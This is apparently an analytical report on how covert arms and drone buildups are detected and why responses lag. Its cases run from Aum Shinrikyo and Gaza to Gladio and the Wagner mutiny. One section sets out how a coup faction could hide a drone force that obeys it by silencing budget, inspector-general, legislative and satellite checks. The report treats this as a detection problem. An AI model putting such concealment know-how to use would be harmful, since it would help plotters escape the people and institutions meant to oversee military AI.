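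That August, it came to light that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. According to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by Takashi Kakimi, who headed criminal investigations at the National Police Agency, the agency knew about the purchases and knew that one of the Matsumoto casualties was a judge in a lawsuit involving Aum. But the local police had fixed on a Matsumoto resident as their suspect.

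In September, lawyers who opposed Aum told the police of another prefecture that fumes were killing plants near the Kamikuishiki site, according to Hirata (2001). The agency heard about the fumes from that police force only at the end of the month. It ordered soil tests in October and had the result on 16 November.

The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) reports that nine days after the soil result, Kakimi's bureau had a plan to send in 600 investigators within two to three months. The stated reason for the first search would be that Aum had confined a former nurse. On 15 December senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature. In February they settled on a search in early March with about 3,000 investigators, but that was also delayed.

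Jurisdiction was part of the problem. The agency wanted Tokyo's much larger police force to take part, but there was no known case against Aum in the capital until members abducted a notary's employee there on 28 February. Even then, officials who met on 19 March couldn't agree on the final arrangements for a search on the 22nd, and the subway attack took place on the morning of the 20th.

Kakimi blames "our indecision", but also says the police lacked enough evidence to arrest suspects in the confinement cases. Officers also needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency before they could safely enter a nerve-agent plant. These are fair reasons for a delay of some weeks, but under their November plan, the police would have begun searching by late February, more than three weeks before the attack. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that they hadn't expected an attack. In January, an American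 analyst, Kyle Olson, had suggested that terrorists were behind Matsumoto and would strike the Tokyo subway next, though he didn't name Aum.

The detection lag was therefore about 12 months from the start of the plant, and the response lag was another four. The police were able to act on a large scale. By early September 1995 they had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 people.

Even weak police pressure hindered Aum. Its leaders feared a search, so the group disguised its production equipment and later dismantled it. They also threw away their purest sarin some months before the subway attack, which would have killed more people had they used it. But the prospect of an actual raid also prompted the attack, which the leaders hoped would disrupt the investigation. Six members of the Tokyo police were Aum followers, so one of them may have warned the group.

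A single informant might not have helped much. Danzig and colleagues think someone who knew only about Aum's search for uranium would have considered the group bizarre but basically harmless, while one who saw only the chemical work would have thought it highly capable. Former leaders were still correcting the researchers' account more than 15 years later.

### Arms production in Gaza, Mosul and Myanmar

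In Gaza, Hamas and smaller groups made rockets for about two decades while Israel watched them closely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fertilizer, frustration fuel Gaza's rockets* (January 2008) describes a 26-year-old who had already been making rockets for almost five years. Israel and Egypt imposed a tight blockade in 2007, but smuggling continued. When Egypt later shut hundreds of smuggling tunnels, local production grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021).

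Before the fighting of May 2021, the Israeli military estimated that Hamas had 7,000 rockets and some 30,000 fighters, The Jewish Press reported. In The Media Line's *Made in Gaza*, Israeli researcher Kobi Michael said that Hamas had made most of its arsenal itself, with Iranian knowledge, and that the quantity didn't surprise specialists. But the estimate was probably rough. A Gaza-based expert quoted in Jewish News' *Yet still they come* argued that Israel couldn't guess the arsenal's size because Hamas made it locally. Closing the tunnels had reduced the supply of foreign rockets, but it also left fewer chances to count weapons as they crossed the border.

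Israeli forces learned much more about weapons production in Gaza after they invaded in late 2023. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that it had flourished "right under Israel's nose". One worker told interrogators that a car collected him at seven each morning and took him to workshops and garages in an industrial area along Gaza's main road. The rockets could reach nearly all of Israel, but they didn't end the blockade or win Hamas any territory. Israel had known for years that the industry existed and bombed Gaza in several wars, but it couldn't close the workshops without sending in troops.

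Islamic State produced arms on a larger scale after it seized Mosul, in northern Iraq, in June 2014. Its ideologues had proposed arms factories as early as 2013 to avoid depending on dealers, according to HSToday. The main study is *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State’s military production* (2016) by Conflict Armament Research, which later examined the North Korean missile in Kharkiv. Its investigators travelled with Iraqi forces into eastern Mosul and inspected captured workshops. Islamic State made tens of thousands of weapons, according to The Cipher Brief, and its managers kept inventories, checked quality and forecast production. The group had set up one plant in a church hall, Stars and Stripes reported.

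The investigators also described a "robust supply chain" of raw materials from Turkey, according to Iraq Oil Report's *Islamic State made weapons in Mosul up to military standards*. The group therefore depended on cross-border trade, and outsiders could trace some of its purchases. After 30 months of collecting evidence in Iraq and Syria, the investigators already knew that the group made its own arms, but they didn't realise how well organised production was until they saw the workshops. They then dropped their earlier term "quasi-industrial" as too weak. One interviewee told DW that the arms supplemented Islamic State's other firepower. The arms helped the group hold Mosul for three years, until Iraqi forces retook the city in July 2017.

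Myanmar's resistance groups have made armed drones since the 2021 military coup. LSE (2026) cites a count of more than 2,100 drone strikes by these groups at over 600 locations. By mid-2025 nearly every large group had its own drone unit, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). A 27-year-old IT engineer led the unit in Karenni state, on the Thai border. An NDTV opinion article put the cost of one Karenni design at around $5,000 and said this was "not a polished defense industry".

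The head of the junta admitted that drones had forced his troops out of some positions, and said that an alliance of armed groups had dropped 25,000 bombs in a single offensive, according to the Oman Observer. But ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts, found from 17 interviews that the army kept its air superiority and invested heavily in its own drones. By July 2025 jamming and supply problems were crippling the resistance fleets. The Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* adds that the drone units were short of money and too scattered to coordinate large operations easily. Dispersal probably makes the workshops harder to destroy, but it also makes their output harder to combine into one force.

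### The surprise attacks of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries near Russian bomber bases. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, said preparations had taken one year, six months and nine days, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Forces News reports that the service used five lorries, one of them near a base in Siberia some 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, and that the drivers didn't know what they were carrying. According to the service, only a few people knew the detailed plan.

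Russia's services missed all of it. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre that studies Russia, says this was because they underestimated both Ukraine's abilities and the threat to places deep inside Russia. Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, at a cost to Russia of up to $7 billion, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Ukrainian officials said 12 were destroyed, while Russia admitted only that several were damaged.

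Israel attacked Iran twelve days later. Its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had reportedly spent months smuggling in parts for hundreds of small drones, according to FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025). An Israeli source told Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* that the operation had taken years to prepare. The drones hit air-defence radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli aircraft began striking over 100 targets, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*.

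The Ukrainian and Israeli operations both had a government's intelligence, money and workshops behind them. Ukraine built its drones before taking them across the border, so Russia had to notice a few loads of cargo, which is harder than finding a factory on its own soil. Israel's operation was closer to a hidden workshop, because its agents reportedly sent parts into Iran for assembly.

Both governments also built their forces for a single surprise attack. Ukraine wanted to destroy aircraft and did not need to hold the airfields afterwards. Israel's drones opened the way for an air force that was already approaching. Coup plotters, however, would have to hold the capital after their first attack.

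### Size, territory and the missing cases

| Force | Reported scale | Duration | What its opponents knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 100 people at the plant, 1,000 rifles planned | 16 months from starting the plant to the Tokyo attack | Traces of sarin after 12 months | Raids two days after the attack |
| Gaza's rocket makers | 7,000 rockets in 2021 | About 20 years | The industry, but not its exact size | Israeli invasion |
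| Islamic State | Tens of thousands of weapons | About 3 years in Mosul | That it made arms, but not how well | Loss of the city |
| Myanmar's drone units | Over 2,100 strikes | Since 2021 | That the units existed | Still active in mid-2025 |
| Ukraine's lorry drones | 117 drones | 18 months | Apparently nothing | Used in one attack |
| Israel's drones in Iran | Hundreds of drones | Months, after years of planning | Apparently not enough to stop them | Used in one attack |

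The forces that stayed hidden until they struck had at most a few hundred drones. Larger forces were common knowledge, and they lasted because their opponents couldn't reach the workshops without a war. These cases don't quite show that a force of thousands can't stay hidden, because nobody in the table tried to keep the existence of a force of 10,000 drones secret in a country with working police. Hamas and Islamic State openly admitted that they were armed and hid only the places and quantities.

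Political or legal protection can keep investigators away from a group, just as control of territory can. Aum's religious status made the police hesitate, and the Russian mercenary company Wagner had its own government's backing. Officials might also be slow to search a large company with government contracts.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. At the Karenni price, 10,000 drones would cost $50 million, or a twentieth of Aum's reported assets. The price presumably excludes storage and security, but a rich private group could afford several times that amount. The drones would be much less capable than Shaheds.

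The known cases are a biased sample. Ukraine published details of its operation within days because it had succeeded. If Russia had stopped nine similar operations at the border, both governments might have had reasons to keep quiet, and outsiders would know mainly about the tenth. Two successes in a fortnight are therefore weak evidence of how often such operations succeed. Police who foil a domestic plot early may also charge the plotters with a minor explosives offence without learning how large a force they intended to build.

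Hiding looks easier than it is when foiled plots go unreported, and harder than it is when secret forces are never discovered. Grimes's sample has the second bias because it leaves out secrets that were never exposed. There is no good way to estimate how many foiled plots or secret forces are missing from the record. NTI describes a similar problem with biological terrorism, where analysts have very few cases to work from.

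Aum's weapons programme nearly went undiscovered. In 1990 its members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin at targets around Tokyo, perhaps 20 to 40 times by Nakagawa's count. The material was harmless, and nobody noticed. If Asahara had lost interest in weapons in 1992, the public would probably never have heard of the programme.

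## Factions that control their own state's intelligence services and regulators

The people best placed to detect a covert buildup are usually officials of the state where it happens, so detection depends heavily on whether they are part of it. Six followers in the Tokyo police may have been enough to warn Aum Shinrikyo of a coming raid, and a group that ran the police could have cancelled the raid.

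When a whole state hides weapons from foreigners, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its officials help keep the secret. A faction that hides a force from the rest of its state must also deceive ministers, legislators and rival agencies, though it may command some of the people who would normally investigate. A ruler who builds a personal force under lawful secrecy probably has the easiest task at home, because officials who know about the force may have no right to discuss it and no reason to think it improper.

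A faction can greatly reduce its risk of detection by controlling and silencing some of the channels that might expose it. If it silenced three of five independent channels, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting a buildup in a given year, the chance of detection that year would fall from 67 per cent to 36 per cent.

### Germany's hidden army

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. An Allied control commission sent inspectors to check. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses*, the army broke the rules from the outset. It hid weapons from the Allies, and it secretly armed, paid and trained an illegal paramilitary force, the Black Reichswehr. The army couldn't control this force, and in 1923 some of its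 members attempted a coup from the fortress town of Küstrin. Regular troops stopped them, and the organisation did not survive the failure, according to Military Wiki's *Black Reichswehr*.

Something like the Black Reichswehr seems to have continued. In November 1926 a Socialist newspaper alleged that a Black Reichswehr reserve existed in Silesia, with 40 officers training it on army parade grounds. The Wairarapa Daily Times (1926) reported that employers' associations in Breslau were collecting the money, so parliament would not have seen it in any budget. The navy also had a secret fund, which Captain Walter Lohmann invested in businesses including a film company. The fund became public in 1927 only because the film company got into financial trouble and a Berlin newspaper investigated.

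The army took its most incriminating work abroad. Its programme in the Soviet Union began in 1921 with the approval of General Hans von Seeckt and the knowledge of Chancellor Joseph Wirth, according to doc.surf's *German rearmament*. Speidel (1953) describes a front company with offices in Berlin and Moscow. The company was meant to help German firms such as Junkers and Krupp build up Soviet arms production, and to obtain artillery shells that Germany could neither make nor buy from the Allies. These industrial ventures had only partial success. The army later ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. Allied inspectors had no right to visit any of them. The flying school trained only about 120 fighter pilots, so the army mainly gained experience and tested designs rather than building up a force.

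The inspectors in Germany understood fairly well what was going on. In a report summarised in the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), they accused Germany of obstructing them, secretly keeping surplus weapons and concealing the military training of young people. Their final report described hidden arms, militarised police, new fortifications and army regulations suited to the forces of a great power. According to *Germany's Obligations*, the Allies kept this report secret from 1927 until 1933, when a Belgian senator had parts of it published.

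The Allies withdrew the inspectors at the end of January 1927, after Marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *International Momentous Transition* said that Foch knew better than anyone that this was untrue, but that Germany had disarmed enough for France to be safe. That was a defensible judgement of Germany's strength in 1927, but after the withdrawal nobody had the right to check whether it remained true.

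### December 1926

The Soviet link had become public only weeks earlier, partly because Junkers, a supplier, had lost money on its aircraft factory near Moscow and set out its grievances in a memorandum. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a left-wing article from the time, says the memorandum had been available for nine months before the scandal. On 3 December 1926 Frederick Voigt, the Manchester Guardian's Berlin correspondent, published details of the Junkers agreement, planned poison-gas plants and a munitions ship that had sunk on its way from Russia. A passage from Frank McDonough's book *The Weimar Years*, reproduced on the blog Far Outliers (2024), recounts the story.

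On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, took the matter to parliament. He also accused the army's leaders of illegally evading the limit of 100,000 men, according to The Weimar Republic's *December 1926*. *Crisis in Reichstag* reported that opponents shouted "knave" and "traitor" and that the Nationalists walked out. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer the speech. Wirth defended the policy of securing the Polish frontier, which he blamed for most of the irregularities, according to the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926). The Communists opposed the German army, but the story embarrassed Moscow too, and *Secret Arming* reported that a Communist speaker denied any dealings between the army and Russia.

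The government lost a confidence vote the next day and resigned. By the end of January Marx was chancellor again, with the Nationalists in his cabinet. The army kept its Soviet sites until 1933, although, according to *German Political Crisis*, observers generally thought after the resignation that secret arming must fail.

In October 1928 another Social Democrat, Franz Künstler, published a key to the army's code names, in which aeroplanes were "cases" and Junkers was "the firm N.N." According to *Germany and Soviet*, the Times's correspondent wrote that the documents, if genuine, confirmed a story already current but "never clearly established". Hermann Müller, also a Social Democrat, was now chancellor, and *War and social upheaval* says he approved secret rearmament himself. Detection had taken about five years and never led to an effective response. In that time, a secret that the army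 had shared with a few politicians became government policy.

### Gladio and the stay-behind networks

During the Cold War, Western intelligence services set up secret "stay-behind" networks to fight on if the Soviet Union occupied Western Europe. Italy's was called Gladio. In November 1956 the CIA and Italian military intelligence planned a force of 1,000 men with a training base in Sardinia and 139 hidden weapons dumps, according to press reports collected in Statewatch's *Operation Gladio*. Italy's prime ministers were the only elected politicians who knew about it. The Militias Guidebook says that some countries' networks were secret even from their prime ministers.

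The secret lasted until 1990, when Felice Casson, a magistrate investigating a 1972 bombing that killed three policemen, found documents about the network in the military secret service's archives. Allegations that the network was involved in terrorism remain disputed. The CIA's arms caches in Austria became public only in 1996.

These networks were small, ranging from dozens of recruits in some countries to hundreds or even thousands in others, according to the foreword to Ganser's *NATO's Secret Armies*. Italy's planned force had about seven men per weapons dump. It needed no factory of its own, and its buried rifles produced no heat or deliveries to detect. At Grimes's lower leak rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only a 13 per cent chance of exposure in 34 years, so it isn't very surprising that this one held. At the higher rate, exposure would have been almost certain.

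Gladio is good evidence that a state can hide a thousand fighters and their weapons for a generation, but not that it could hide the production of 10,000 drones. Plotters with official protection may not need that many, though, since the coup in Dahomey took only 60 troops. Even the people running Gladio lost track of some of its weapons, and never recovered those in 12 of the arms dumps they broke up in 1973, according to *CIA Organized Secret Army in Western Europe*.

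### Which domestic checks a faction could silence

Forethought imagines a head of state or officer abusing procurement to build a loyal automated guard. The plotters might not have to hide the machines, which could be ordinary army drones from the usual supplier. They would only need to hide whose orders the software would follow in a crisis, and satellite images and customs forms could not show that.

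| Check | An officer who controls procurement | A head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Classified budget | Could bury the purchase in a larger programme | Could also limit who hears about it |
| Export licensing | Needs no licence for goods bought at home | Could also order officials to approve exceptions |
| Inspector general | Could mislead, but not dismiss | Could often dismiss |
| Legislature | Could mislead | Could rely on a loyal majority, but would find it hard to silence every member |
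| Courts | Could withhold files as secret | Could also delay obeying a ruling |

The money would be easy to hide in a US defence budget of roughly $850 billion. At the price in Alabuga's contract with Iran, 10,000 Shaheds would cost about $2.9 billion, or a third of one per cent of that budget. For the most sensitive programmes, American law lets the defence secretary brief only the chair and senior opposition member of each defence committee. These legislators might learn how many drones the army was buying but not how the drones' software had been trained.

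Export licensing would add little. A foreign supplier's government might ask who wanted the parts, but "the army" would be a true answer.

Inspectors general are a better check, because they can examine secret programmes from inside. But the US defence secretary can block an inspector's inquiry on national security grounds, although Congress must be told. The president can also remove the inspector. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

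Courts can get access to secret files, but usually only after someone has brought a case. The Italian magistrate Felice Casson was investigating the deaths of three policemen, and he still needed the prime minister's permission to search the archives. German courts protected the army's secrets, and in 1931 they convicted Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of a Berlin weekly, for publishing an article about secret military aviation.

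A legislature is the hardest of these checks to silence, because any member can speak out. Scheidemann's speech helped bring down a government within a day. But the army's programmes continued, because they did not depend on that government and enough members of parliament wanted them kept secret.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several providers would also help detection, because a rival company could recognise an odd specification and might have a commercial reason to complain. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. Removing them would be a warning sign, though probably an ambiguous one.

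### Watchers outside the faction's control

The outsiders closest to a faction are rival agencies, such as a finance ministry or another armed service, which may notice an officer's private project and have their own reasons to object. They are less useful against a head of state, who can give orders to all of them. Foreign journalists are harder to stop because they work outside the state's jurisdiction; German prosecutors could threaten a Berlin editor but had no power over a newspaper in Manchester.

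Many of the best commercial satellites belong to American companies, so they are also not fully independent of the US government. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that since 1992 these companies have needed a licence that lets the government order them to withhold images, a power called shutter control. The government has never formally used it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. A 2020 revision of the rules limits any restriction to the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

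Informal pressure has restricted satellite images much more than the rules have. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by four days and then by fourteen. It insisted the decision was its own (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). On 4 April it began withholding the images indefinitely, this time at the government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Its competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it was already restricting access under its own policy.

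Planet Labs had restored access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the fighting resumed that month. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that by November, restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces were not officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Ballinger and Toombs (2026), in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, say the companies cooperate because the US government is their biggest customer.

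The United States has also asked foreign governments for restrictions. At its request, the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay on images from two types of European public satellite that show part of the Gulf of Oman. Two weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of that order void, so it is unclear whether the delay itself ended.

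Delaying the release of satellite images by a day or two weeks hardly matters to someone looking for a factory that takes months to build. An indefinite hold could hide the whole period when the floor plan is visible. Sam Lair, who had studied the new enrichment building at Yongbyon, told CJR that two weeks was enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting, and he suspected the real reason for the longer hold was embarrassment. These restrictions covered foreign war zones, but a president who wanted to hide a site at home could make the same request and truthfully call the site military.

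Such a request would not cut off every source of imagery. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how The Washington Post got around the blackout. Its reporters located 128 images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They counted at least 228 damaged buildings and other items across 15 American sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reports that European companies also took on customers whom American companies had stopped supplying.

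Sentinel-2 images are free but coarse, with pixels 10 metres wide. A 38,000-square-metre drone hall would cover about 380 pixels, and a 400-square-metre workshop only four. The images could confirm that the hall existed, but an investigator would need sharper ones to learn much more. Some newer suppliers of satellite images are only partly independent. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, but it made them with a Finnish company, which is subject to European export controls.

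### Whether foreign services would share a warning

A foreign service may know a lot and still keep quiet. In both historical cases, the best-informed foreign government was a partner in the secret. The Soviet Union hosted the German army's schools, and the CIA helped plan Gladio. The Allies knew about much of Germany's other cheating and chose to tolerate it.

A friendly intelligence service today would normally pass a warning to its counterpart, which might be the agency the faction controlled. It could go to legislators or the press instead, but it would risk its sources and the alliance over something a ruler could explain as an ordinary secret programme. A hostile service would have less to lose by publishing, but people would be less likely to believe it. Scheidemann had led his country's government, and opponents still called him a traitor for repeating charges from a British newspaper.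 An accusation from Beijing about an American president's drones would probably get a worse reception, even if it were true.

A foreign service can partly overcome this distrust by releasing evidence that others can check. The Post's readers did not have to trust Iranian state media, because the reporters had compared its pictures with European ones. But comparing pictures can't show whose commands a drone's software will obey. A foreign service would need a copy of the software or an insider's testimony to show that, and publishing either could reveal the source of the leak to the faction.

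## From detection to action: the Wagner Group and other forces that were known

Publishing proof of a hidden force doesn't stop it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The arms control debate was then mostly about how to catch secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought it neglected what would happen next. He argued that even a high chance of detection won't deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, 2001). He had made the same case in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum.

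A little algebra shows why he was right. Let d be the chance that outsiders detect a buildup in time, and r the chance that they then stop it. If the builder gains G by succeeding and loses L by being stopped, going ahead is worthwhile when:

d × r < G ÷ (G + L)

For a builder who wants success as much as they fear failure, the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9 and r is 0.3, the product is 0.27, which is below 0.5, so the builder goes ahead. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.30, but doubling r would raise it to 0.54 and deter the builder.

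Iklé also doubted that restoring the military balance after a violation was enough to deter cheating. A cheat who risks losing only an illegal advantage can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, L is then close to zero and the right-hand side is close to 1, so almost any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. Coup plotters usually risk prison or worse, so they are easier to deter if they expect anyone to act.

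The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that it didn't expect to hide. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned this kind of radar there, and American officials had thought such a breach very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. According to Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, the Soviet Union built it anyway because it expected the response to be tolerable. The United States demanded for over six years that the radar be taken down, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed. It was the only one of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied that was resolved peacefully. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because they looked only at agreements that somebody broke.

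### Why responses come late

Governments often hesitate because they are unsure what a force or factory is for, as British officials were about Iraq's steel tubes. Acting can also take more money or effort than governments are willing to commit. Koch and colleagues say Britain and France were tired of enforcing the Versailles Treaty by 1927, while Germany still badly wanted to escape it. Divided authority delayed the raid on Aum Shinrikyo. Sometimes officials find the force useful, or fear that acting against it will start a larger fight.

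The table compares response lags for four cases, counted from the first correct identification by an outsider.

| Case | Identified | What followed | Response lag | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's supergun | September 1989 | Customs seized tubes in April 1990 | 7 months | Poor sharing of information |
| Syria's reactor | March 2007 | Israel bombed it that September | 6 months | Caution about evidence and escalation |
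| Alabuga drone plant | June 2023 | Sanctions from December 2023, but output grew | Over 3 years so far | Cost and risk of acting inside Russia |
| North Korea's enrichment | November 2010 | Sanctions and talks, but enrichment grew | 16 years so far | Fear of war, and protection by China and Russia |

In the two shorter cases, a single government could act alone against a small target. Police could similarly act alone against a private company, unless the plotters controlled the police. But even a six-month response could come too late. Outsiders took seven months to identify the drone plant at Alabuga. If they took that long to identify another plant and six more months to stop it, a one-year buildup would already have been complete for a month.

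### Acting on uncertain evidence

Governments can shorten the response lag by acting before they are sure. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models when this leads to preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. If everyone can see a military investment, the threat of such a war deters it and peace holds. If the investment might go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish its weapons in secret, before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Better detection therefore protects states wrongly suspected of arming, as well as the states that feel threatened.

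*Peaceful Uncertainty* is more optimistic. It models states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that models assuming perfect foresight predict too much war. A state unsure how strong its rival will become has less reason to attack now. The two models make different assumptions about what states can see, so they don't contradict each other. Both are about conflict between states, whereas a government investigating a company has milder options than war.

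Those options matter because the evidence needed depends on the cost of being wrong. If p is the chance that the force is real, D the damage it would do and C the cost of a response that would stop it, acting makes sense when:

p > C ÷ D

If a coup would do 1,000 units of harm and an inspection would do one, an inspection is justified when officials think a coup is at least 0.1 per cent likely. A military strike that would do 300 units of harm would need a likelihood of more than 30 per cent. Officials can't measure these quantities, but they could still inspect on slight suspicion and use force only when their suspicion is much stronger.

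A mistaken strike also makes the next accusation harder to believe. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that US officials linked to chemical weapons. Roberts notes that the officials apparently failed to persuade their critics, and that many allies had come to see American evidence of violations as unreliable. He adds that allies may find it easier to argue about evidence than to agree to penalties.

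### Wagner's growth

The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, shows how long a state can tolerate a widely known private force. *State, non-state, or chimera?* (Lauder, 2024) dates its founding to an agreement on 1 May 2014 between Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had made a fortune in catering, and Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces soldier. The idea may not have been Prigozhin's. According to a Russian report summarised in Meduza's *New report claims to describe inception of private military company* (2019), the military's Joint Staff asked him to manage the company, and he began hiring in 2013 against his wishes.

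Wagner had about 100 fighters in eastern Ukraine within a month of its first deployment, around 250 by early 2015, and at least 450 by the time the main fighting there ended. It then went to Syria, where the Russian military supplied its heavy weapons. It reportedly received a quarter of the revenue from the oil, gas and mining sites it captured and guarded there. It later took contracts in Libya and several other African countries.

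Denis Korotkov, a former policeman working for the St Petersburg news site Fontanka, did much of the early reporting. He told Berg (2017), in *People think it doesn't affect them. But it affects everyone*, that he had first dismissed stories about such a force as tall tales. In autumn 2015 he heard that its men were leaving for Syria, and obtained contracts and non-disclosure agreements. Detection therefore took about a year and a half. In December 2016 Utkin appeared on television at a Kremlin reception for decorated heroes. The following August, Fontanka published about 40 personnel files and said it had more than 2,000. Korotkov estimated that about 5,000 people had served in Wagner by then.

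The Defence Ministry's spokesman called the reports rumours. Korotkov thought the files would be harder to deny than his earlier articles, because nobody would forge 40 consistent sets of papers. But he complained to Berg that people enjoyed the story as exotic reading and ignored the "illegal armed formations right here in Russia".

Other investigators worked out who was behind Wagner. New Lines Magazine's *The Fallen Mercenaries in Russia's Dark Army* describes leaked airline records showing that Utkin and senior officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, flew on tickets bought together. Ukraine's security service had also intercepted a call between Utkin and a GRU colonel. Bellingcat's *Putin Chef's Kisses of Death* (2020), written with Russian and German partners, presents evidence that the Russian state ran Wagner, supposedly Prigozhin's private army.

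Russia denied its link to Wagner until after the group's mutiny. On 27 June 2023, President Vladimir Putin said the state had fully funded Wagner, paying it more than 86 billion roubles, or nearly $1 billion, between May 2022 and May 2023 (Lieber Institute, *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group*, 2023). He said Prigozhin's catering business had earned another 80 billion roubles by feeding the army.

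Most of Wagner's growth came in a few months from late summer 2022, when it recruited 35,000 to 45,000 prisoners, who expected a pardon after six months of fighting. In January 2023, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) put its strength in Ukraine at about 50,000, including 40,000 convicts. That total was roughly 500 times Wagner's size in mid-2014. By then, outsiders could follow the group in detail. The White House also released images of five railway wagons that had collected weapons for Wagner in North Korea.

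At the same briefing, five months before the mutiny, an official called Wagner a "rival power center" to the Russian military. American sanctions had done little to limit the group. That July, a British parliamentary committee concluded that its government had "under-played and underestimated" Wagner for nearly ten years, according to CNN (2023). Russia's government could have stopped Wagner much earlier, since mercenary companies were illegal under Russian law and the group depended on the army for ammunition. But Wagner was useful to Moscow because it fought where the government didn't want to admit involvement, brought in money and supplied expendable men for the assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut.

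### The mutiny of June 2023

By the end of 2022 Prigozhin was publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding shells from his men. The defence ministry took over prison recruitment in early 2023. On 10 June it ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused, and Putin backed the ministry. ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin* calls the order the apparent final trigger for his mutiny.

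The times below come from Pir-Budagyan (2023), in *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour*.

| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June, 9.25 pm | Prigozhin says Wagner will punish those responsible for Russian deaths and destroy anyone who resists |
| 9.49 pm | He says he has 25,000 men |
| 24 June, 2.03 am | He says they have entered Russia from Ukraine |
| 5.15 am | Footage shows armed men around the southern military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don |
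| 7.42 am | Prigozhin claims to hold the city's military sites |
| 10.00 am | Putin condemns the mutiny and promises punishment |
| 2.36 pm | A Russian news outlet reports a column about 360 kilometres from Moscow |
| 7.25 pm | Prigozhin says his men are turning back |

American agencies had signs of a plan days before Wagner's rebellion in June 2023. They briefed senior officials on 21 June and a few congressional leaders the next day, according to Deccan Herald's *US suspected Wagner boss was preparing to act against Russia*. Bertrand, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *US gathered detailed intelligence on Wagner chief's rebellion plans*, report that the agencies knew where and how Wagner meant to advance, but not exactly when. The United States shared the intelligence with only a few allies, including senior British officials. American officials feared that if they spoke publicly, Putin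 could accuse them of organising a coup.

Russian officials apparently knew too. Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard, said afterwards that Prigozhin's camp had leaked plans for a rebellion between 22 and 25 June. He had an obvious reason to deny being surprised, but Western officials also told the Wall Street Journal that the plot had been discovered. They said Prigozhin had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov on a visit to the south, but the domestic security service found out two days beforehand, so he moved early. If that is right, Prigozhin's original plan failed because it was detected, but Wagner still got into Rostov.

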